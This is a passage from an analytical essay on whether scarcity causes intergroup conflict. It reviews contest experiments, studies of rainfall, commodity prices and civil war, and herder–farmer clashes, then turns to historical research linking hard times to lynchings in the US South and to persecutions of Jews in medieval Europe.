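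Let the prize be 100, and let the players spend x and y. The first player's expected profit is

100 × x / (x + y) − x.

A player should keep spending as long as one more unit raises his expected winnings by more than 1. If he spends x and his rival spends y, he reaches that limit when 100 × y / (x + y)² = 1. Two equal players will spend the same amount, so x = y and the condition becomes 100 / (4x) = 1, which gives x = 25. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only his own spending. If the first player cuts his spending to 20, his expected profit falls from 25 to about 24.4, and if he raises it to 30, his profit falls to about 24.5.

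Each player therefore spends 25 for an even chance at a prize worth 100, and expects a profit of 25. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize. If they had tossed a coin for it and spent nothing, each could have expected 50. Neither player has any feelings about the other. The waste comes entirely from the structure of the contest, so waste alone, like killing alone, is poor evidence of enmity.

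Real players spend more than this. Roman Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed thirty such experiments and found that most reported overspending. In the median experiment, players spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. Some players also spend money when the prize is worth nothing, which suggests that people like winning for its own sake, as Tajfel's boys may have.

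*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Klaus Abbink, Jordi Brandts, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues, 2010) had groups compete in the contest. Each member decided how much to spend for the group, and each member of the winning group received the full prize. In theory, group size should not affect total spending, because a self-interested member gains as much from an extra unit of spending as a lone player would. A group of four should therefore spend 25 in total, with each member hoping that the others will spend it. In the experiment, groups spent much more than individuals did, and toward the end the losses in the group contests were 257% of the predicted level.

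Loyalty to one's own group could explain this result without any hostility toward the other. If the four members of each group cared about the group's joint winnings, the prize would be worth 400 to the group, the condition for the last unit would become 400 / (4x) = 1, and each group would spend 100. The two groups together would lose 200, four times the selfish prediction of 50. The actual losses, about 128 on this scale, lie between the two, so they could have come from people who cared somewhat about their companions and not at all about the other group.

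When members could pay to reduce a companion's earnings as punishment, losses rose to 869% of the prediction, or about 435 on the same scale, which is more than the whole prize was worth to the winning group. Part of this sum may be the cost of the punishments themselves, but the groups clearly fought harder once members could punish each other for holding back. The Sherifs had seen something similar in the camps, where a group's norms drew in boys who had no quarrel of their own. In the laboratory, a means of enforcing the norm was enough to produce this effect, and using it left people's own groups worse off.

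### Attack and defence

In Tullock's contest both sides want the same prize, so one cannot tell whether a player spends out of greed or out of fear that the other side will win. Carsten De Dreu, Jörg Gross and their colleagues gave the two sides different roles in experiments published in 2016 as *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*. They ran 92 contests with 276 people, each between three attackers and three defenders. Players could spend part of their money on their group's strength, and they did not get it back whatever the outcome. If the attackers spent more than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise both sides kept what they had not spent.

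If each player starts with 20 units, each group has 60. If the attackers spend 30 and the defenders 24, the attackers take the defenders' remaining 36 and end with 66, leaving the defenders with nothing. If both spend 24, the defenders survive and each group keeps 36. If the attackers spent nothing, and the defenders trusted them enough to spend nothing too, each group would keep its 60.

The defenders spent more than the attackers, coordinated their spending better and survived roughly 70% of the attacks. Letting group members punish each other raised spending on attack more than on defence, but did not make attacks more successful. When group members decided one after another, and so could see earlier choices, attackers coordinated better and won about twice as often.

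De Dreu and Gross (2019) draw on these results in *Revisiting the Form and Function of Conflict* to argue that most conflicts have one side that wants to change the status quo and another that wants to keep it, and that the two sides have different motives. On this view, much of what looks like mutual hostility is one group defending itself against another. The defenders in the experiment had nothing to gain from the attackers' losses but still spent heavily, because they stood to lose everything. Realistic conflict theory usually assumes that rivals have the same motives, so it does not predict which group will start the fight when one holds the water and the other wants it.

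The attackers gained whatever they took. To test whether people want to hurt others when they gain nothing from it, experimenters need a game in which players can only destroy what others have. Several researchers have used such games to study shortage.

### Changing how much there is

Even small children share less fairly when resources are scarce. *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited* describes experiments in which children shared toys between two puppets. With two toys, nearly all the children gave one to each puppet, whether or not the puppets belonged to different groups. When the toys did not divide evenly, the children favoured the puppet from their own group. An earlier study found the same pattern when children gave things out on behalf of a doll. They shared fairly when there was enough for everybody, but when there were two items for four recipients, they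 gave the items to the doll's own group.

A child with one toy and two puppets can give it to only one, and may use group membership to break the tie. This is a much weaker effect than the scarcity claim requires, since no child took anything away from a puppet that already had it. Pechar and Kranton mention a 2010 experiment with adults in which members of low-status groups showed less bias when they thought they could hand out an unlimited amount. So a shortage seems to bring out a preference for one's own group that people can ignore when there is plenty.

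For *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann studied destructive behaviour among people who live with real shortage, herders who share grazing land in southern Namibia. The herders came from two areas with similar cultures and ways of life, but the land in one area produced less grass. They played a game in anonymous pairs, in which each player could give up a little of his own money to destroy a larger part of his partner's, with no gain to himself. Herders from the area with less grass destroyed their partner's money more often.

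This comes closer to showing a wish to harm than anything in the contest experiments, because greed cannot explain the choice. Long competition for grass may teach people to count a neighbour's loss as their own gain. But the herders' victims were other herders, and the game had no out-group. It is evidence that scarcity can make people spiteful, but it does not show whether scarcity turns that spite toward another group. The comparison is also between only two areas, which could differ in ways that nobody measured, however many herders played.

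*Environmental Stress Increases Out-Group Aggression and Intergroup Conflict in Humans*, by De Dreu, Gross and Lennart Reddmann (2022), added scarcity to the contest between attackers and defenders. In some contests, players risked randomly losing money they had not spent on fighting. Players in these contests reported more stress. They also joined attacks more often and coordinated them better, so attacking groups won more often, but the cost of fighting left players poorer.

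De Dreu and his colleagues emphasize the psychological strain, but the risk also made attacking less costly. If a unit that a player keeps has an even chance of disappearing, it is worth only half a unit on average, so spending it on an attack costs half as much. Even a calm player would then attack more. Separating the two explanations would require causing the same stress without putting the money at risk.

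These players were uncertain about how much they had, whereas Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma (2019) studied a predictable shortage in *The Effects of Scarcity on Cheating and In-Group Favoritism*. They visited a coffee-growing village in Guatemala before the harvest, when money was short, and again after it, when the villagers had cash. Both times, the villagers could cheat in a game to earn money for themselves or for somebody else. They cheated for themselves about equally in the two periods. When they cheated for others, they favoured members of their own group after the harvest but not before it.

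This design has an advantage over the Namibian one because it compares a village with itself, and the result is evidence against the scarcity claim. But the result concerns generosity toward the in-group, and poor people may have less to spare for anyone. The villagers did not compete with the other group for the harvest. People may also stay calmer in a lean season that comes every year and ends predictably than in an unexpected drought.

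## Rainfall, prices and armed conflict

Economists have used unexpected droughts to study whether a loss of income leads to war. Poor countries have more civil wars, but this does not show that poverty causes them, because war also destroys farms and factories, investors leave when they expect fighting, and bad government can cause both poverty and rebellion. Researchers therefore look for income shocks, which are sudden changes in earnings from an outside cause. They find most of them in weather and world prices, which individual herders and farmers cannot control.

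The method depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the outside cause affects fighting only by changing incomes. If a drought also keeps dirt roads passable, so that soldiers and rebels can reach each other, the researcher would wrongly attribute some of the fighting to poverty. Researchers cannot prove the assumption. They can only think of other ways rainfall might affect violence and check each one.

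### Rain, growth and civil war in Africa

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, applied the method to 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They chose Africa because its farmers depend on rain. In the median country, only 1% of cropland was irrigated. For each country and year, they recorded the change in rainfall from the previous year and whether there was a civil conflict, defined as fighting between the government and an organised opponent that killed at least 25 people that year. There was a conflict in 27% of the country-years.

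Their calculation has three steps, and a simplified version with their own estimates gives nearly the same answer as the full one:

1. When rainfall fell by 20%, about a normal swing from one year to the next, economic growth that year fell by 0.98 percentage points.
2. The same fall in rain raised the chance of conflict in the following year by 2.44 percentage points.
3. If rain affects conflict only through income, then 2.44 divided by 0.98, or about 2.5, is the number of points by which the chance of conflict rises for each point of growth lost.

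In the full calculation, which uses two years of rainfall together, each one-point fall in growth raises the chance of conflict by 2.55 percentage points. A five-point fall therefore raises it by nearly 13 points, almost half of the average 27%.

This last figure, the one usually quoted, describes a much larger shock than rain normally causes. Based on the first step, rainfall would have to drop by about 100%, to no rain at all, to cut that year's growth by 5 points. An ordinary bad year, with 20% less rain than the last, raises the chance of conflict from 27% to a little over 29%. The larger figure assumes that a deep slump from any cause affects conflict in the same way as a small one caused by drought, but more strongly.

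Rainfall also predicts economic growth rather weakly. The F-statistic, a measure of the strength of this link, was 4.5, while statisticians commonly want at least 10. Without using rainfall, Miguel and colleagues found almost no relation between growth and conflict within countries. They suspect that errors in African income statistics hide a relation, though they admit some of their results cast doubt on this explanation.

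Several checks supported the result. The following year's rainfall was unrelated to the current year's growth, as one would expect if the first step measures a real effect of rain on growth. Rainfall had no clear effect on tax revenue or on the length of usable roads. The effect on smaller conflicts came a year after the rain failed, so any direct effect of heat on violence, separate from its effect on income, would have had time to fade.

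Under realistic conflict theory, we would expect a stronger effect in countries with several ethnic groups, since these would compete for whatever was left. Miguel and colleagues found no such difference, but their estimates on this point were too imprecise to rule one out. Their own explanation, which has little to do with rival groups, is that drought leaves young men without work, so armed bands can recruit them cheaply, and weak armies cannot stop this.

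Two wars show how rebels' motives can differ. In Sierra Leone, rainfall fell by 10% in 1990, and rebels started a war in 1991 with the help of troops from Liberia. They later recruited many village school drop-outs, and the main attraction seems to have been the freedom to loot, which does not require hatred of anyone. The war in Niger comes closer to realistic conflict theory. Droughts in the 1970s and 1980s killed many of the cattle on which the Tuareg, a herding people, depended. Thousands of Tuareg who had emigrated to Algeria and Libya came back in the late 1980s, found the government's aid inadequate, and then went through two years of falling rain before fighting broke out. They had a shared grievance, but their opponent was the state rather than a neighbouring people competing for the same pasture.

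### Ciccone's objection

In a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone (2011) objected to the earlier article's use of yearly changes in rainfall. Suppose a district normally gets 100 centimetres of rain, has one wet year with 130, and then returns to 100. Its rainfall drops by 23% between the second and third years, which counts as a bad shock even though the third year was normal. A war in the fourth year would then count as evidence that drought causes war, when the only unusual event was the wet year.

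Ciccone showed that using only changes in rainfall can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose that more rain makes conflict more likely, with a weight of 0.05 for this year's rain, 0.05 for last year's and 0.15 for the year before that. If rainfall varies independently from year to year, a researcher who uses only changes in rain will estimate a weight of (2 × 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.15) / 3 = −0.033 for this year's change and (0.05 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.15) / 3 = −0.067 for last year's. Both are negative, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that rain makes conflict less likely.

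When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead of its year-to-year change, conflicts in the original data were more likely to start two years after a wet year, but not clearly more likely to start after a dry one. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict. His later paper, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (2013), argues more generally that methods not designed for passing shocks can make bad years seem to raise the risk of conflict when they lower it.

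Miguel and Satyanath's reply, *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), repeated the full calculation with amounts of rain. The estimated effect of lost growth fell from 2.55 to 1.9, and its statistical significance became borderline (p = 0.053). Ciccone had not explained why heavy rain two years earlier should start a war. Miguel and Satyanath argued that people may respond to a loss compared with what they have become used to, so a return from a very good year to a normal one could feel like a setback. This idea is reasonable and fits the Sherifs' view that a group's perception of its situation matters, but it changes the claim, because people would be taking up arms out of disappointment rather than hunger.

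Miguel and Satyanath conceded that rain stopped predicting African growth after 1999, perhaps because economies had grown outside farming. Their method depends on that link, so the lack of a relation between rain and conflict in recent data does not show that poverty no longer affects conflict. They were more worried about differences between editions of the data, since a result that depends on the edition is not secure. The newest conflict records had a correlation of only 0.85 with those they had used in 2004, and the new rainfall figures had a correlation of 0.89 with the old ones. Both sides agreed that researchers should study areas smaller than a country.

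### Combining the studies of climate and conflict

By 2013 many researchers had linked the weather to violence of one kind or another. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies that compared a place with itself at different times. They excluded comparisons between places, because Norway and Nigeria differ in much more than climate. Where they could, they reanalysed the data with one common equation:

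conflict = β × climate + a constant for each place + a constant for each period + error.

The first constant absorbs whatever makes one place more violent than another in every year, and the second absorbs whatever affects all places at once, which leaves β as the effect of a change in the weather. They also rejected results from analyses that held income constant, because if drought leads to war by making people poor, comparing only equally poor people hides the effect.

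They expressed the results per standard deviation, a measure of how far a place's weather typically departs from its own average. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) updated the temperature estimates in *Climate and Conflict*. The table gives the percentage rise in conflict for each standard deviation toward hotter weather. The first two rows also include shifts toward more extreme rainfall. The weighted averages count precise studies more heavily.

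| Estimate | Conflict between groups | Violence between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, all climate measures, median | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Hsiang and colleagues, all climate measures, weighted average | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| Hsiang and colleagues, temperature only, weighted average | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Burke and colleagues (2015), temperature only | 11.3 | 2.4 |

These are relative increases, so a rise of 11.1% takes a risk of 10 in 100 to about 11 in 100. Hsiang and colleagues estimated that 90% of the effects on group conflict lie between −5% and 32%, so in some settings bad weather may go with slightly less conflict. Still, all 27 modern estimates for temperature had the same sign, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

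Much of this violence has no connection with competition between groups. The 60 studies include experiments in which drivers honked more and police officers in training used more force in the heat, although none of them were short of resources. Heat seems to make people more aggressive through some unexplained bodily mechanism, so a war in a hot year could result from lost harvests, increased aggression or both. Rainfall is a better guide than heat to competition over resources, and its effects are smaller. The 2015 review estimated the cumulative effect of rainfall on group conflict over two periods at 3.5% per standard deviation.

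In *One Effect to Rule Them All?* (2014), the Norwegian political scientist Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues, including Ciccone, disputed a companion review by Hsiang and Burke. They argued that the review had combined events that do not belong together, such as riots, land invasions, changes of leader and civil wars. Many of the studies also used the same African wars, so ten studies might amount to two or three independent ones. The average depended, too, on which estimate the reviewers took from each study. After correcting for some of these problems, Buhaug and his colleagues judged the evidence mixed and inconclusive.

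Hsiang and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by recalculating the averages without assuming that the studies were independent, and they reported that the main findings held. They had no comparable answer to the objection about combining unlike events. An average of 11.1% for "conflict between groups" is hard to use if it describes neither a riot nor a civil war.

In *Sampling Bias in Climate–Conflict Research*, Courtney Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and found that it concentrates on places where violence has already occurred and places that are convenient to study, such as former British colonies, rather than on the countries most exposed to climate change. This bias affects the figures in the table less than it may seem to, since each study compares a place with itself. But it limits how far the figures apply elsewhere, and it means the literature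 will contain few accounts of how people got through a drought in peace.

Because the reviews disagreed, Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, questioned at length eleven experts from several disciplines, including Buhaug and Burke, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier dispute. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. All agreed that it had some effect, but they ranked poverty, weak states and several other causes well above it. They were least certain about how climate affects conflict.

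The newest review, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* by Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and colleagues (2024), covers 80 studies. They again found that extreme weather raises the risk of conflict between groups, but the average effect was smaller than before. Three of them, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, also wrote *Climate change and conflict* for general readers, in which they call the new estimates "somewhat smaller" and expect climate change to raise group conflict by 4.9% to 9.8% by 2050.

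"Somewhat" looks like an understatement. In 2013 Hsiang and colleagues expected most places to warm by 2 to 4 standard deviations by 2050. At 13.2% per standard deviation, that would have meant 26% to 53% more group conflict. The new projection's upper figure is twice its lower one, which suggests that it assumes the same warming. If so, the effect is now about 2.5% per standard deviation, less than a fifth of the earlier one. The effect on violence between individuals has barely changed, at about 1.9%. As studies accumulated, the evidence that weather drives groups in particular to fight became much weaker.

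### Cheap fighters and valuable land

A loss of income can make people more willing to fight, because they give up less by leaving their work. But it can also make fighting less rewarding, because there is less to seize.

Suppose a young farmer can earn 10 units from his crops this season, or abandon them and join a band that wants to take over a neighbouring valley. If the band wins, his share of the valley will bring him 5 units a season for the next nine seasons, or 45 in all. He puts the chance of winning at one in five, so joining is worth 9 to him, less than the 10 he would give up, and he stays at home. Then a drought halves this season's crop. He would now give up only 5 by joining, which is still worth 9 because the valley will recover, so he joins.

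If instead the price of the crop halves for good, he again gives up only 5, but the valley is also worth half as much, so joining is worth 4.5 and he stays at home. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel made this argument in 2009, and it explains why economists care whether a shock is temporary or permanent. Finally, suppose his harvests are normal but somebody finds oil under the valley, raising his share to 10 units a season. Joining is then worth 18, so he joins even in a good year, though he feels the same about the people in the valley in all these cases.

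Country-level evidence fits this only partly. Ciccone notes that changes in world commodity prices usually last much longer than changes in rainfall, so the example predicts that a fall in price should have little effect. Yet Markus Brückner and Ciccone (2010) found that African civil wars were more likely to break out after the price of a country's main exports had fallen, which may be because a poorer government is easier to attack. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014) used a larger set of prices and found no effect on new wars, even in countries at high risk, though rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly.

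In Colombia, violence increased both when the price of coffee fell and when the price of oil rose. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013), compared more than 900 municipalities during the long war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitary groups and the government. Coffee farming needs many workers, and between 1997 and 2003 the price of coffee fell by about two-thirds. Violence rose most in the municipalities that grew the most coffee, where wages and working hours also fell. Oil production needs few workers but brings local governments a lot of revenue. When the price of oil rose, paramilitary attacks increased in the oil municipalities, and so did kidnappings of politicians and community leaders.

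Colombia exports enough coffee that its own war could affect the world price, so price changes might not be independent of the conflict. Dube and Vargas therefore predicted the price from the coffee exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia.

Their result separates two claims that people often merge under the name of realistic conflict theory: that scarcity raises conflict, and that groups fight over what only one of them can control. The coffee municipalities support the first claim, but the oil municipalities count against it because violence rose there as the area became richer. The oil result does fit the second claim. Players in the laboratory contests similarly have reason to spend more when the prize is larger.

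Minerals have a similar effect to oil. Nicolas Berman, Mathieu Couttenier, Dominic Rohner and Mathias Thoenig (2017), in *This Mine Is Mine!*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and tracked violence in each from 1997 to 2010. When the world price of a mineral rose, conflict increased in the squares where companies mined it. They estimate that rising prices may account for up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries in those years. Armed groups that captured a mining area went on to fight more in other places, presumably because mining revenue paid for it.

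Food is a more complicated case because higher prices help farmers but hurt people who buy their grain. Eoin McGuirk and Marshall Burke (2020), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, distinguished fighting for control of land from fighting to take food or other goods. In farming areas, higher food prices reduced fighting over land because farmers had more to lose by leaving their fields. They also increased looting and attacks to seize produce, which had become more valuable just as buyers could afford less of it. In areas without crops, higher prices increased both kinds of violence. These effects partly cancel out when all violence is counted together, so a study that did this might conclude that food prices hardly matter. This may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

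If drought leads to violence by reducing incomes, then protecting incomes should weaken the effect, and several researchers have found that it does. Burke and colleagues describe a study of India in which rainfall had less influence on attacks by the Naxalites, a Maoist rebel movement, where a government scheme guaranteed rural people paid work. In Indonesia, irrigation weakened the link between rain and violence. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the link between heat and murder, but the effect of heat returned to its old level within five years. These studies are better evidence for the income explanation than the national figures are, but they don't show hostility between groups, since a man with a wage may simply be harder to recruit.

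### Herders and farmers

The sharpest test of realistic conflict theory in these data concerns farmers and herders who want the same land. In much of Africa, herders move their animals through farming areas and back each year with the seasons, a practice called transhumance. Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn studied both groups in *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change, and Conflict in Africa* (2024). Traditionally, the groups take turns using the land. Farmers grow crops on it in the wet season, and herders graze their animals there after the harvest, during the dry season.

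Drought upsets the timing because herders with too little grass in their own territory have to move early, and they reach the fields while the crops are still standing. Arriving a few weeks early is enough to turn an arrangement that suits both sides into zero-sum competition, since farmers cannot harvest what the cattle eat.

McGuirk and Nunn combined maps of where herding and farming peoples traditionally lived with records of rain and violence from 1989 to 2018. When rain failed in the herders' territory, conflict rose in neighbouring farming areas during the wet season but not the dry season. This pattern makes rival explanations such as hot weather or general poverty less plausible, because neither would produce violence on neighbouring farmland mainly in the months when crops are in the ground.

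In the farmer–herder conflicts, the herders are mostly Muslim and the farmers mostly Christian. McGuirk and Nunn calculate that the early movement of herds accounts for a sizable part of the recent rise in religious conflict in Africa. Someone who knew only the names of the two sides might mistake a dispute that began when cattle entered a millet field for a religious one. The dispute may still become religious if each side comes to blame the other's faith for the trouble, as the Sherifs' account of hardening stereotypes would predict.

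In *Heat and Hate*, Ulrich Eberle, Dominic Rohner and Mathias Thoenig studied how temperature affected the same conflict, using data on violence across Africa from 1997 to 2014. One additional degree Celsius raised the probability of conflict by 54% in areas where farmers and herders both live, and by 17% elsewhere. If the 17% reflects the general effects of heat, from poor harvests to short tempers, the remaining 37 points would be the added effect of having two groups with rival uses for the land. The difference remained when Eberle and colleagues accounted for ethnic divisions, but mixed areas may differ in other ways, such as having fewer police.

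Political power changes how rainfall affects conflict. McGuirk and Nunn found that drought led to less fighting where herding peoples had more power in the national government, while development aid projects generally did not help. Andrea Guariso and Thorsten Rogall found a similar pattern when they compared rainfall in the homelands of neighbouring ethnic groups. According to Burke and colleagues, conflict was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group received less rain than its more powerful neighbour. The rainfall gap between groups mattered as well as the amount of rain, which fits the theory better than a simple shortage does. This also supports Duckitt's point about groups of unequal power.

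Both studies of herders and farmers examine violence between people who live off the land, the kind of conflict that realistic conflict theory describes best. In the 2004 study of rain and civil war, the most cited article on drought and conflict, Miguel and colleagues could not examine such violence because their records covered only conflicts in which a government fought. They named clashes between herding groups in northern Kenya as an example of what they had to leave out.

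### What records of violence leave out

All these researchers counted attacks, battles and deaths. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel define conflict as events in which the normal ways of settling disputes fail, a definition that does not cover what the people involved feel. The database entry is the same whether a herder strikes a farmer to save his starving cattle or because he has come to hate farmers. Enmity would be easier to recognise if the records distinguished taking a harvest from burning grain that the attackers could have eaten.

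The seasonal timing of attacks offers a small clue about whether hostility outlasts competition. If wet-season clashes between farmers and herders had created the kind of lasting norm the Sherifs described, one might expect more attacks in the dry season too, when the harvest is in and the two groups no longer need the land at the same time. McGuirk and Nunn found no such increase after a drought. Either the hostility faded with the competition, or people kept it to themselves, or the herders had moved on by then. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking both sides before and after.

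Records of violence also come from journalists, aid workers and officials, who miss much of what happens in remote places. A drought may change both the amount of fighting in an area and the number of people reporting it, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results.

Most shocks are not followed by war. In the African data from 1981 to 1999, a new conflict began in 7% of the years that followed a peaceful one. If one standard deviation of bad weather raises that risk by 11.1%, as the 2013 review estimated, the risk becomes about 7.8%, or one additional conflict in roughly 130 such years. With the effect of about 2.5% that the newer projection implies, it would be one in nearly 600. These effects matter across a continent and over decades, but they are far too small to support a general rule that hardship makes neighbours fight. In Niger, the droughts of the 1970s and 1980s brought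 little fighting while they lasted, mainly because so many Tuareg left for Algeria and Libya.

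## Scarcity and violence in history and prehistory

Because we know who the victims of lynchings, pogroms and expulsions were, researchers can ask whether hard times turned people against a particular group and whether that group competed with its attackers. Counts of battles and raids rarely show whom people blamed for a bad harvest.

### Cotton and lynching

In a lynching, a mob kills somebody for an alleged offence without a trial. Lombardi and Mriziq (2022), in *Saving lives one bale at a time*, report that the Tuskegee Institute, a black college in Alabama, documented 4,743 lynchings in the United States between 1882 and 1968. Ninety percent took place in the South, and 72% of the victims were black.

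In *Minor Studies of Aggression* (1940), Hovland and Sears compared the yearly number of lynchings of black people from 1882 to 1930 with the value of cotton and with the Ayres index, a measure of national business activity. Lynchings were more common in years when the economy was bad. They explained this with frustration-aggression theory, which Sears and four colleagues had published a year earlier. According to the theory, people feel an urge to attack when something keeps them from a goal, and the urge grows with the size of the obstacle. The urge is strongest toward whoever seems responsible, but people hold back if they expect punishment.

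Hovland and Sears argued that when cotton prices were low, white southerners attacked people who could not retaliate. They could not attack the price itself, and the merchants and landlords whom poor farmers might associate with it could fight back. Hovland and Sears saw a parallel in elections, where voters can safely punish the people in charge. In one count, the president's party kept power in seven of eight elections when rainfall was above normal and lost it in six of seven when rainfall was below normal.

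Frustration-aggression theory predicts that people attack whoever is vulnerable, even a group that has nothing to do with their troubles, while realistic conflict theory predicts that they attack their rivals. Black southerners were both vulnerable and, for white tenants and labourers, rivals for land and wages, so a correlation between cotton prices and lynching would fit either theory. Both explanations were already in circulation by 1944, when the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal published *An American Dilemma*. The book treats the correlation as demonstrated and adds that most observers blamed the lynchings and riots around the First World War largely on increased competition from black people.

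### A correlation that depends on the years

In 1946 the psychologist Alexander Mintz showed that the link between the economy and lynching became much weaker after accounting for the long decline in lynching. Two series that drift in opposite directions will correlate even if neither affects the other. Joseph Hepworth and Stephen West reanalyzed the data in 1988 with better methods. They predicted each year's figure from the trend and earlier years, then analyzed only the difference between the actual and predicted figures. This suits a theory based on frustration, because a poor year that everyone expected should frustrate people less. Unexpected changes in lynching had a correlation of −0.42 with unexpected changes in the Ayres index, but only about −0.20 with those in the value of cotton.

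Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, reproduced these figures and then changed the period and the economic measure. The table gives the correlations between the economic measures and lynching, which should be clearly negative if hard times lead to lynchings.

| Economic measure | 1882–1920 | 1882–1930 | 1882–1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres index | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.13 |
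| Value of cotton per acre | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Growth in national product per head | −0.04 | −0.17 | 0.06 |

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two series share. With the Ayres index, this proportion is about 18% over the period that Hovland and Sears studied, but less than 2% if the series continues to 1938.

The strongest correlation also depends on Hepworth and West's decision to convert the number of lynchings to logarithms, which measure proportional changes. Lynchings fell from 102 in 1898 to 51 in 1922, and then to 17 in 1925. The second drop is smaller in number but larger in logarithms (0.48 against 0.30), so the 1920s strongly affect the result. Without the conversion, the correlation with the Ayres index for 1882 to 1930 is −0.20.

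Lynchings fell during the two worst years of the Great Depression, when the link between frustration and violence should have been clearest. Real national product per head fell by 8.5% in 1931 and by 15.4% in 1932, while lynchings fell from 20 to 12 and then to 6. Lombardi and Mriziq attribute the decline of lynching in the 1930s partly to a federal farm programme that reduced the demand for labour, but that programme began in 1933, so it cannot explain the fall in 1931 and 1932.

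Green and colleagues also compared monthly police records of hate crimes in New York City from 1987 to 1995 with the city's unemployment rate, which fell to 4.3% and then rose to 13% during that period. They calculated 65 correlations, covering crimes against five groups and delays of up to a year between unemployment and crime. Four were statistically significant, and only two of those were in the predicted direction. At the usual threshold, about three would be significant by chance.

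In mostly white areas of the city, hate crimes were more common where minorities were moving in faster. This fits the idea that residents were defending their neighbourhood against newcomers, which is closer to the Sherifs' theory than to Hovland and Sears'. But residents may have been hostile for reasons other than competition for housing.

Green and colleagues offer two reasons why a bad economy might not produce such attacks. First, the urge to attack may fade before a mob can gather. In one experiment, rats that had received an electric shock became more aggressive toward a target that appeared two seconds later, but not toward one that appeared after six. Second, people need somebody to tell them whom to blame. Officials who defended lynching in public usually accused black people of moral offences, not of taking jobs. Some unions and politicians did blame black workers for lower wages,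 and such propaganda preceded the St. Louis riots of 1917. The Sherifs' theory also requires such blame, so a slump without it is a poor test of their theory.

### Local harvests and competing workers

National figures can hide local differences, because a small national cotton crop raises the price and benefits any district with a good harvest. Lombardi and Mriziq therefore used local harvests in 67 districts of the ten main cotton states. Heavy rain in May damages young cotton, so they used May rainfall to isolate the changes in yield caused by weather. The studies of drought and civil war use the same method and make the same central assumption.

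At least one lynching occurred in 56 of the 199 observations (28%). Each additional inch of May rain raised the chance of a lynching in the year beginning that August by 5 to 7 percentage points. An increase of just under two inches, a typical variation in rainfall, cut yields by roughly 10% and, at the higher estimate, raised the chance of a lynching by about 13 points. The relation was clear in the districts that planted the most cotton and absent in those that planted the least.

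This is a large effect from a small sample. Each district appears about three times, and one of Lombardi and Mriziq's checks could use only 32 districts, presumably because the others had a lynching in every sampled year or in none. They found no link between yields and lynching until they added rainfall to the analysis. They argue that comparing the two directly is misleading because other conditions affect both. That is possible, but it means the result depends entirely on the rainfall data.

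If poor harvests did lead to lynchings, the reason might have been misplaced blame, which Lombardi and Mriziq favour, or competition for work. In *Lynchings, Labour, and Cotton in the US South* (2014), the economic historian Cornelius Christian argues that when low cotton prices reduced the demand for labour, white workers used lynching to scare away black competitors. In a related paper, Christian found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's lynchings was associated with 6.5% to 8% more black people leaving, and with 1.2% higher farm wages across the state.

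These figures show that white workers could gain from lynching, a gain that frustration-aggression theory does not require. They are weaker evidence of the killers' motives, because a small rise in the state's wages went to every worker there, whether or not he had joined a mob, and white landowners lost labour. In a later article, *Lynchings, labour, and cotton in the US south* (2017), Christian accepts that a wish to police sexual relations between black men and white women may complement the economic motive.

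Tolnay and Beck (1995), in *A Festival of Violence*, made the best-known case for an economic explanation of lynching, using a new inventory of victims from ten southern states. They found that lynchings and cotton prices moved in opposite directions. In an earlier article they had found this pattern only up to 1900, and suggested that segregation laws, migration and the shrinking role of farming had ended it. Green and colleagues consider even that more limited finding too sensitive to small changes in method. The evidence for a link is strongest for the late nineteenth century and for districts that depended on cotton, and it does not extend to hard times in general.

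### Cold summers and the persecution of Jews

Few peasants competed with medieval Jews for land or work, since many Jews were merchants and, increasingly, moneylenders. The Church condemned lending at interest, but farmers and towns needed credit, and rulers allowed Jews to supply it because they could tax the proceeds. Contemporaries compared Jews to sponges that soaked up the people's money until the ruler squeezed them. This income gave rulers a reason to protect Jews.

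Economists have tested whether bad harvests broke this arrangement. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017) collected records of 1,366 persecutions (821 expulsions and 545 pogroms or other serious violence) in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. The records came from an encyclopaedia of Jewish history, and the temperatures from reconstructions based on tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents. They compared each city with itself across five-year periods, counting only periods when Jews lived there.

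In an average five-year period, a community had about a 2% chance of persecution. After five years in which the growing season was about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance was 3% to 3.5%. Temperatures in later years were unrelated to persecution, as one would expect if the cold was a cause. The effect of cold was about twice as large in weak states as elsewhere.

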